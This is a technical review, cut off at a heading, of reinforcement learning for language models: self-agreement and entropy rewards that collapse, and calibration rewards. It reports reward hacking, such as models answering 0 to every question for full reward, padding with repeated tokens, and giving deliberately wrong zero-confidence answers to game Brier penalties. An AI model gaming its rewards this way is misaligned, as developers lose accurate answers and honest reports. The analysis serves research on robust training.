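*RISE-RL* (2026) uses scoring rubrics to guide a model's exploration during reinforcement learning. For creative writing with Qwen3-4B, it improved every measure of quality and raised the diversity of sets of six responses by 5.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with rubric scores made coherence and style worse. The diversity gain is relative to Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through post-training and may have lost much of its variety then.

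Other methods try to restore variety before reinforcement learning starts. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first continues pretraining on varied creative writing, then adds back part of the weight changes that taught the model to follow instructions. It then applies reinforcement learning that encourages varied stories while keeping them complete and faithful to the prompt. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) uses supervised training alone, on texts written partly by a base model and partly by its post-trained version. This made stories more varied with little loss of quality, and the models also did better in later reinforcement learning on mathematics.

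## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself usually makes it more accurate at first, because its most common answers are right more often than its rare ones. After long training on many questions, the model can give the same answer to all of them and still earn full reward. These rewards penalize output variance more directly than any other term in use, because a model can raise its score only by becoming more consistent or more confident. Developers use them mainly where they have no answer key.

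### Three rewards that need no answer key

All three methods keep the usual GRPO step and change only how responses are scored. Majority voting, the TTRL reward, gives 1 to responses that match the group's most common final answer and 0 to the rest. This produces the same update as a checker would if the most common answer is right, but reinforces the error just as strongly if it is wrong.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low token entropy instead. Their method, RENT, computes the entropy H(t) of the next-token probabilities at each of a response's T positions and sets

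R = −(1/T) Σ H(t).

RENT gives the largest advantage to the response with the lowest average entropy in its group. It doesn't use the final answer, so it also works on free-form text, where responses rarely match closely enough for a vote.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called *self-certainty* in a method they named Intuitor. With V tokens in the vocabulary, it is

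S = −(1/(T·V)) Σ Σ log(V·p(v)),

summed over all positions and all tokens v. This is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's next-token distribution, so it is zero when every token is equally likely.

Self-certainty and low entropy both measure confidence, but they can give different results. Self-certainty weights every token equally, so a model can raise it by making unlikely tokens even less likely. In the running example, where A, B and C have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, self-certainty is 0.32. Moving nearly all of C's probability to B gives 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001 and raises self-certainty to 1.73. The sharpened distribution of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 has about the same self-certainty, 1.75, but its entropy is only 0.15 nats, while the previous distribution's is 0.62. A model can therefore receive a high self-certainty reward while two answers still have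 substantial probability.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 7,500 math problems with three different rewards and the same KL penalty. GSM8K tests grade-school math, and the last two benchmarks test programming. All figures are percentages.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
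| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked almost exactly as well in mathematics as training on the true answers. Rewarding self-certainty led to slightly smaller gains in mathematics but much larger gains in programming, which was not part of the training.

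RENT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five benchmarks from 50.2% to 57.7%. Some of that gain probably has little to do with confidence, because rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the right format raised the average to 52.8%, and so did random rewards. Majority voting reached 55.9% and self-certainty 55.5%. RENT's lead over majority voting came entirely from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and the two methods were about equal on the other four benchmarks. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K, where accuracy hardly changed. Most of the gains therefore show how well a model can adapt to questions it has already seen.

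### Why the most common answer takes over

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem about rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer. Let p be the probability of that answer. If each round of training fully optimizes the reward, with a KL penalty of weight β toward the previous round's policy, it multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by exp(1/β). Repeating this drives p to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

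Real training takes only a small step in each round. He et al. cover this case by assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every step raises its probability. These assumptions don't guarantee that the probability approaches 1, because it could instead rise from 0.70 toward 0.80 in ever smaller steps. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves a cleaner version of the result, which assumes that each round reaches its optimum, that the reward is an average over all possible groups of samples, and that the starting model has a single most likely answer.

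The assumption about the majority is reasonable for large groups. If two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the less likely one wins the vote in about 13% of groups of eight, but in fewer than one in 1,000 groups of 64. A KL penalty toward the original model would keep p below 1, but at β = 0.04 it would leave all other answers with a combined probability of about one in 170 billion.

To see what this does to accuracy, suppose every question has two possible answers. The model gives its favorite with probability 0.7, and the favorite is right on 80% of the questions. A single sample is then right with probability

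0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

If training makes the model always give what was previously its most common answer, accuracy rises from 62% to 80%. The model has learned nothing new, since a majority vote over many samples would already have been right 80% of the time before training. Its confidence in that answer goes from 0.10 below the answer's accuracy to 0.20 above it. Pass@10 falls from 99% to 80% because the model no longer produces the right answer on questions where its most common answer was wrong.

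More generally, if each question has two answers and the favorite is right on a share s of the questions, training changes sampled accuracy from 0.3 + 0.4s to s. Training therefore helps only if s is above one half. On harder questions where the favorite is right 40% of the time, accuracy drops from 46% to 40%. The reward also reinforces every other property of the favorite answer, including its honesty or dishonesty.

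He and colleagues observed this sharpening on individual problems. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with a reward based on the probability of the tokens it sampled. On 22 of the problems, training did not change whether the model's greedy answer was correct. On the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

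### One answer to every question

According to the theorem, accuracy in the two-answer example should settle at 80%. In practice it can fall much further, because the reward only compares answers to the same question. A policy that answers 0 to every question earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward stops changing the policy.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw this outcome in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps, and the model ended up answering 0 to every problem with a reward of 1.0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly through a problem about an irreducible fraction but put 0 in the answer box. *Can Large Reasoning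 Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the reference model both jumped at about the time accuracy on held-out tests collapsed, so a jump in KL could serve as a warning.

Rewarding low entropy can fail even more completely. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to minimize entropy, it eventually produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

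Rewarding low average entropy per token encourages repetition. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30 nats. If the model adds 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 nats each, the average falls to 0.039, although the useful part of the response is the same. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports this failure on programming problems. Accuracy peaked at 16.6% around step 30 and fell to 13.9% by step 160, while responses grew from 7,290 tokens to about 8,100, close to the maximum length. With three optimization passes over each batch, accuracy fell to 8.3%. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

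He et al. compared five rewards of this kind on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Two entropy-based rewards led to repetition, and rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rahman et al. found self-certainty less robust, as it collapsed with every model and subject they tried.

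These failures come from the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. In He and colleagues' comparison, training the same model on the same data with the true answers did not lead to collapse, and entropy fell more slowly than with majority voting.

Wrong labels alone don't explain the collapse either. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answer with the model's own most common wrong answer in up to 70% of the training problems, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science. Those wrong labels stayed fixed and differed from problem to problem, so answering 0 everywhere would have earned little. Majority-vote labels change with the model, so if it drifts toward answering 0, the labels become 0 too. A frozen copy of the model isn't a safe scorer, though, because Zhao and colleagues found that a policy learned to exploit a fixed self-certainty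 scorer.

### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues found that more training data made models trained with majority voting less robust, although it usually has the opposite effect. They trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the self-assigned reward kept rising as the answers got worse. They suggest that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes, but that fitting many problems changes its behavior everywhere.

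Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more precise explanation based on a toy model. Each of N questions has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of + on question i are

z_i = u_i + λv.

The parameter u_i affects only that question, while v shifts all questions toward the same answer. In a language model, v could stand for a general preference for a certain number. With three samples per question, a majority-vote reward pushes the log-odds at an average rate of

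F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of +. The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each question moves toward its current favorite.

If half the questions favor + and half favor −, each with probability 0.70, the pushes have the same size, 0.08, and cancel in v. If sampling noise then shifts v slightly toward +, the probability of the favored answer rises to 0.75 on the questions that favor + and falls to about 0.65 on those that favor −. The pushes become 0.09 toward + and 0.07 toward −, which moves v further toward +. This feedback continues while the favored answers' probabilities are below about 0.79. Above that, the push weakens as confidence grows, and small imbalances die out.

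Whether the shared shift wins depends on how quickly the questions become confident. Each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects the signal from all questions. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle and the imbalance has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in when

λ² · N · log(0.096 / F)

exceeded about 2.6, where F is the size of the push at the start and 0.096 is its largest possible value. At λ = 0.1 the formula gives a threshold of about 1,900 questions for favorites that start at 0.70. In simulations that started at 0.62, the threshold was 536. In the runs that collapsed, the self-assessed reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50, because every question ended up with the same answer. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near 0.80, as in the two-answer example.

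Ding then trained a very small Transformer to decide which half of a six-digit input has the larger sum. Training never collapsed when the network's design ruled out a shift shared by all inputs, and it collapsed again when Ding added such a shift back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but predictions of individual outcomes based on the untrained network's properties were correct in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding tested no pretrained language model, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of He and colleagues' result.

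*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer 64 ten-option questions with a single letter and rewarded it for agreeing with itself. The model mostly settled on the same letter for all the questions. This happened even though 64 is well below the 128 problems that were safe in He and colleagues' experiments, so there is probably no safe number that holds for every task. Single-letter answers without reasoning may also collapse more easily than worked solutions.

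### When agreement is a useful signal

Rewarding agreement works when the model's confidence tracks correctness on the questions the user cares about. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting helped only Qwen models with extra pretraining on mathematics. He and colleagues got stable gains by training and testing on the same 40 problems from a mathematics competition, where the model's most common answers were often right.

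The training questions seem to matter less. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which almost all of the model's majority votes were wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet accuracy improved on two other sets of competition problems. They conclude that sharpening carries over to questions where the model's most common answer is right. Better formatting could explain part of the improvement, though, since even random rewards raised scores in Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still calls the question of when label-free training works "unsettled".

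He and colleagues also use collapse to test models. They train each model with majority voting and count the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards match those of a checker. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary RLVR, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test requires no answer key, but detecting collapse as they define it does require one.

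Supervised training beforehand can also change the outcome. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on worked reasoning, and training it with majority-vote rewards then improved its mathematics. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. The gains were larger when they first continued pretraining the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

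### Can a better reward prevent collapse?

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, try to stop the model from taking the shortcut of directly raising the probability of a popular answer. Their *outcome-masked GRPO* still computes rewards from the final answers but leaves the answer tokens out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning and the formatting. The reward is also softer, because it equals the share of the group that gives the same answer. In the running example, the reward is about 0.70 for A and 0.20 for B. To estimate these shares better, the model also reads pairs of its own responses and gives a short answer after each pair.

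The table shows average scores in percent over nine benchmarks. *Co-rewarding* compares answers across rewordings of a question.

| Model | Majority vote | Co-rewarding | Outcome-masked | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.9 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Outcome masking came within 0.7 points of training on the true answers for every model, and it did not collapse during the runs. For the methods that did collapse, Ye and colleagues reported the best checkpoint, so the table understates outcome masking's advantage for a developer who has no answer key and can't tell when to stop. When they trained on the test questions, their method beat majority voting by 4.24 points. But their method changes both the reward and the update, so these comparisons don't show how much the mask contributes. The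 mask also leaves the incentive in place, since a model can still learn to write reasoning that leads to 0 on every question and would earn full reward for it.

Agreement across rewordings of a question has the same weakness, since a model that always answers 0 agrees with itself however the question is worded. *Co-rewarding* still reports stable training where plain majority voting collapsed.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVo, a method that scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. After each step of a solution, CoVo measures how likely the model finds each candidate answer. A response scores well if its own final answer is the most likely candidate after most steps, and if the last step that favors a different answer comes early. CoVo also rewards novelty, in the form of reasoning steps that the model considers unlikely. A 3-billion-parameter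 Llama model trained this way reached 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with true answers. However, if all responses give the same answer, no step can favor a different candidate, so the agreement part of the score is at its maximum. Only the novelty reward then works against a constant answer, and the comparison with GRPO doesn't test whether it is strong enough in long runs.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, a bonus for varied answers prevented collapse only above a threshold that depended on the training setup. With the bonus at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, all runs collapsed, and at about 1.2 times, none did. This test shows that the answers stayed varied but doesn't show whether they were correct. Ding tried a bonus for variety across questions, which still let the model become confident on each one. It prevented collapse and preserved accuracy in the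 toy model. In the small Transformer, it stopped the network from giving the same answer to every question, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, concludes that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. A small amount of such evidence may be enough to prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model based on its own evaluations of its responses, and accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

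## Do these methods make models overconfident?

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness usually leaves a model overconfident, but not always more overconfident than it was before training. Whether overconfidence increases depends on how researchers measure confidence and how much accuracy improves. Rewarding a model for accurate confidence estimates removes much of the overconfidence, often with a small loss of accuracy.

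### Three ways to measure confidence

Researchers use two other measures of confidence besides sampled agreement. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigned to the text it wrote, either the final answer alone or the whole response. A *stated number* is a figure such as "80%" that the model writes when asked how sure it is.

Narrowing the output distribution raises token probability and agreement between samples, even if the model has learned nothing, as in the running example. The model's stated confidence may not change, because it comes from separate tokens that the model writes after the answer. If the model usually wrote "80%" before training, it may still write "80%" afterward.

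Token probability has a further weakness in models that reason before they answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning usually settles the answer before the model writes it, which inflates the probability of the answer tokens. The paper also cites Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that the confidence scores RLHF models stated were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

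### What training on correctness does to confidence

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics using GRPO with no KL penalty. They report that mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The paper describes its overconfidence figures as results on AIME 2024, but they match its token-probability results averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. It doesn't say how mean confidence was measured. The reported mean confidence after training is too high for either of the paper's measures on AIME 2024, because mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, and that sum is about 0.80 for token probability and 0.92 for stated numbers.

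The table shows averages across the five benchmarks. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence | Right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
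| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Overconfidence rose when confidence was measured by token probability but fell when it was measured by the number the model stated. Calibration error fell on both measures because accuracy rose by 11 points, bringing it closer to the model's already high confidence. Ma and colleagues' formula for overconfidence can't produce a value above the calibration error, yet they report 0.362 for overconfidence and 0.248 for calibration error. They probably averaged over only the overconfident bins. If so, the rise means that the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in those bins, not that more answers were overconfident. The harm is clearest in the last column, where both measures became worse at separating right answers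 from wrong ones.

The effect on confidence is easier to see on tasks where accuracy hardly changes. Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B base model, again without a KL penalty, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. On six other datasets, accuracy was 53.3% before training and 53.9% after, but the calibration error of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The trained model got 46% of these questions wrong, so its calibration error was the same as if it had always stated 100% confidence. On CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was about 90%, such high confidence looked like good calibration.

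Some of that increase may come from how Damani and colleagues asked about confidence. They instructed the base model to give a number, but for the trained model they added a sentence about confidence after the finished answer. When they had the trained model analyze its uncertainty first, its error on the other datasets was 0.39, about the same as the base model's.

Other experiments disagree about the size and direction of the effect. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. The calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 0.34 to 0.48, partly because accuracy fell by four points. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured confidence by how concentrated the sampled answers were. They trained three models on correctness, and each model's average calibration error over four question-answering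 datasets barely changed. The largest change was from 0.173 to 0.186.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found a clear improvement in calibration. Their prompt asks the model to list possible errors in its solution before stating its confidence as a number. The reward did not depend on that number. Over three GRPO runs on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6% and its calibration error fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one also rose, from 0.64 to 0.78, so the improvement didn't come only from accuracy catching up with confidence.

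Yoon and colleagues (2025) and Mei and colleagues (2025), both cited by Damani and colleagues, found that reasoning models can improve their calibration by reflecting on their answers. Mei and colleagues also found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that weight updates that improve an overconfident model's accuracy also harm its calibration. Their proof assumes that the model's mean confidence across its responses is higher than its accuracy, and that right responses have higher confidence on average than wrong ones. An update that raises accuracy moves probability to right responses, which also raises mean confidence. Since confidence is already too high, they conclude that the update makes calibration worse.

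The proof holds accuracy fixed when it computes how a training step affects calibration, but the same step raises accuracy. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, and its confidence is 0.9 for right responses and 0.8 for wrong ones. Mean confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 too high. If training moves ten percentage points of probability from wrong responses to right ones, accuracy rises to 0.60 but mean confidence rises only to 0.86, so the gap between them shrinks to 0.26.

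The same happens in general with a squared calibration penalty, (c − a)². If accuracy can move, the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is

2(c − a) · [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)].

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the covariance can't exceed the variance of R, and for an overconfident model it is strictly smaller. The inner product is therefore positive, and the two goals are compatible. They can still conflict if an algorithm treats an accuracy estimate from a batch of samples as a constant during the update, or if the updates are noisy.

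### Rewarding an accurate number

Damani and colleagues add a calibration term to the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

r = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard way to grade probability forecasts.

They prove that this reward favors both honest confidence and the best available answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

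p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p. It then equals p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. In the running example, suppose A is right 70% of the time. The average reward is 0.49 if the model answers A and states 70%, 0.40 if it answers A and states 100%, and 0.04 if it answers B and states 20%. If the reward depended only on correctness, answering A would average 0.70 whatever confidence the model stated.

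Damani and colleagues removed relevant paragraphs from many HotpotQA training questions, so the model often lacked the information to answer. On HotpotQA, training on correctness alone gave a calibration error of 0.37 and accuracy of 63.0%, while RLCR gave 0.03 and 62.1%. On the six other datasets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, and its accuracy was about two points higher.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, but most of the gain comes from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR's error on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that predicts whether an answer is right did nearly as well as RLCR, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but it requires running a second large model. On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR model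 still sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues keep the two goals apart. In their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), the model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence last. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and answer tokens. The confidence tokens receive their own reward,

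−|q − t|, with t = ½ · (share of the group that is right) + ½ · z.

The group's accuracy is a less noisy target than a single right-or-wrong result. On the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.372 for GRPO, and their accuracy was about the same (60.8% and 60.4%). Ma and colleagues compare DCPO's error with 0.435, but that was the model's error before training.

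*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an absolute difference, unlike the Brier score, doesn't always reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell which of its responses are right. The target t is then about 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average absolute difference is smallest at the median target, 0.85, so the model gets the most reward by overstating its confidence. On a question it gets right 30% of the time, it gets the most reward by stating 15%.

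RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's method, keeps RLCR's reward but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward falls with the squared gap between the two confidences if the answer is right, and with the square of the reasoning confidence if it is wrong. These penalties favor some underconfidence. If both have a weight of 1, a model that is right 70% of the time maximizes its expected reward by stating about 58% confidence in its answer. This may offset the overconfidence that models tend to show on new tasks.

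### How much accuracy does calibration cost?

Ma and colleagues report that RLCR lowers accuracy, scoring 56.5% compared with GRPO's 60.4%. But GRPO's accuracy drops to 57.4% when its prompt also asks for a confidence number, as RLCR's always does. Most of the difference may therefore come from that request rather than the calibration reward.

The table compares results on mathematics. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by the calibration error of the stated number.

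| Study and model | Correctness only | RLCR | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9; 0.26 | 72.7; 0.10 | none |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4; 0.37 | 56.5; 0.14 | DCPO 60.8; 0.13 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 70.6; 0.20 | 68.2; 0.16 | DCPO 72.2; 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9; 0.40 | 54.8; 0.22 | RL-ARC 56.5; 0.18 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6; 0.32 | 66.0; 0.16 | RL-ARC 66.1; 0.15 |
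| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 59.5; 0.35 | 52.1; 0.29 | RL-ARC 56.7; 0.25 |

RLCR was less accurate than training on correctness alone in all six comparisons, though by less than 2.5 points in five of them. Since the best policy under RLCR's reward loses no accuracy, these losses probably come from imperfect training. Separate rewards seem to protect accuracy, because DCPO was at least as accurate as GRPO in both studies that tested it. But DCPO's better calibration did not recur in the three runs by Fan and colleagues, where its calibration error was slightly higher than GRPO's.

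Fan and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to sampling the confidence number as text. If the number varies across samples for a given response, its expected squared error is the squared error of the average number plus the variance. Models trained with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO use only a few different numbers, so right and wrong answers often get the same number.

Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. It calculates confidence by dividing the probability of the first token by the combined probability of both, which needs no sampling. Training fits this value to the results by ordinary regression, so this part is supervised learning. CREDO also makes larger answer updates for responses where the confidence and the result disagree most. In one run on mathematics, CREDO had an accuracy of 75.3% and a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 71.7%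 and 0.174 for GRPO. Without the larger updates, CREDO's accuracy was 72.1%. A simpler design, GRPO with a separate output that learns to predict correctness, had an accuracy of 70.2% and a calibration error of 0.106, so most of the improvement in calibration is possible without changing how the model learns to answer.

### Rewarding agreement only when the answer is right

Yu and colleagues don't ask for a number. They train the model so that agreement between its samples indicates whether the answer is right. For each response, their semantic calibration reward is

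- the share of the group's other responses that have the same meaning, if the response is right
- one minus that share, if the response is wrong.

The full reward adds this term, with a weight that grows from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, to the usual 1 for a right answer. Suppose that five of eight responses give A, one gives B and two give C. At a weight of 1, the total rewards are:

| Right answer | Each A | B | Each C |
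|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.57 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

A majority-vote reward would give A the full reward in both cases. The semantic reward makes a common answer more common only if it is right. If it is wrong, the reward makes the model's answers more varied, so anyone who samples several times can still treat disagreement as a warning. Unlike majority voting, the semantic reward requires an answer key.

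On HotpotQA, a Llama model trained with the method had a calibration error of 0.098, compared with 0.257 when trained on correctness alone, but its accuracy fell from 30.8% to 27.0%. Averaged over four datasets, all three models had calibration errors between 0.11 and 0.13 with the method, compared with 0.19 to 0.26 when trained on correctness alone, and their accuracy was at most two percentage points lower.

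The weight of 1.2 late in training may explain some of the lost accuracy. At that weight, a wrong answer that appears only once in a group of eight receives a reward of 1.20, while a right answer that appears twice receives 1.17. When Yu and colleagues used the agreement term alone, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because scattered wrong answers received higher rewards than right answers that few other responses shared.

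### When a wrong answer pays

A calibration reward can encourage wrong answers, because a model that gives a nonsense answer and states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues continued training a model that had been trained on correctness, using the Brier term alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and both its accuracy and its calibration error fell to zero.

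Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Stating the true probability is always an optimal choice if the slopes of the two functions are

f′(c) = (1 − c)·w(c) and g′(c) = −c·w(c)

for some function w that is never negative. The expected reward of an answer that is right with probability p then changes with c at the rate (p − c)·w(c), so it rises until c reaches p and falls afterward.

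The second condition is that a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one at the same confidence. This preserves the incentive to answer correctly, because when the model states p honestly, its expected reward grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Given the slopes above, this gap can only widen as confidence rises, so it is enough to check that f(0) is at least g(0).

For RLCR with a weight k on the Brier term, f(0) − g(0) is 1 − k, so the standard weight of 1 just meets the condition. With a weight of 2, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0, does better. A logarithmic penalty with a weight of 1 also fails the condition, and a deliberately wrong answer does better whenever p is below about 0.65.

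Tan and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Compared with training on correctness alone, doubling the Brier weight lowered accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, accuracy fell almost to zero. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Rewards that met both conditions mostly kept accuracy close to the correctness-only level, but one lowered it by 13 to 20 points on DeepMath.

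Models don't always exploit a reward that allows gaming. On another mathematics set, BigMath, doubling the Brier weight hardly changed accuracy, even on problems the model usually got wrong. Damani and colleagues saw no gaming on HotpotQA with a logarithmic penalty, though the same penalty drove accuracy to zero in a simple guessing task. Tan and colleagues do not establish when gaming occurs.

Developers can also prevent gaming by not applying the calibration reward to the answer. When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier term only to the uncertainty analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. DCPO has the same safeguard, since its confidence reward never updates the answer tokens directly.

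## Do trained models stop saying that they are unsure?

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model less willing to hedge or to say "I don't know". This is partly because reward models tend to score confident responses higher, and because a checker that marks answers only right or wrong gives no reward for abstaining. Both pressures exist without a stability term. Rewarding agreement between samples would also push the model to treat a question the same way every time, by always answering it or always refusing. The main experiments on abstention varied the reward model, the reward for correctness, the training data or the stage of training, but none varied a stability term.

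### Reward models that favor high confidence

In RLHF, a model learns whatever style the reward model scores highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence alone changes the reward. They took about 3,000 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and ended each response with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The table shows how often ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, preferred each version.

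| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Better response or worse response, no confidence stated | 2,737 | 231 |
| Better response with high or low confidence | 2,884 | 89 |
| Worse response with high or low confidence | 2,598 | 374 |
| Better response with low confidence or worse response with high confidence | 1,198 | 1,754 |

In the third row, the two texts are identical except for the number, and ArmoRM scored the confident version higher 87% of the time. In the last row, the number was enough to raise the worse response's score above the better one's in most pairs. The bias varies between models, and a second model scored the confident version of a worse response higher only 59% of the time.

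Leng and colleagues tested whether the bias reaches the policy by training a Llama and a Mistral model with PPO and asking for confidence scores in some of the training prompts. They then repeated the training with a reward model fine-tuned to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. This lowered the calibration error of the stated scores in all 24 comparisons (two models, six datasets and two ways of prompting), so the original reward model caused part of the overconfidence. Ordinary PPO, whose training prompts did not ask for confidence, raised the error above that of the supervised model in only 11 of the 24.

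These scores are numbers at the end of a response, so the experiment isn't direct evidence that reward models also penalize words like "probably" or "I think" in the text. Such a bias would affect the policy in the same way, though.

### Right-or-wrong rewards pay for guessing

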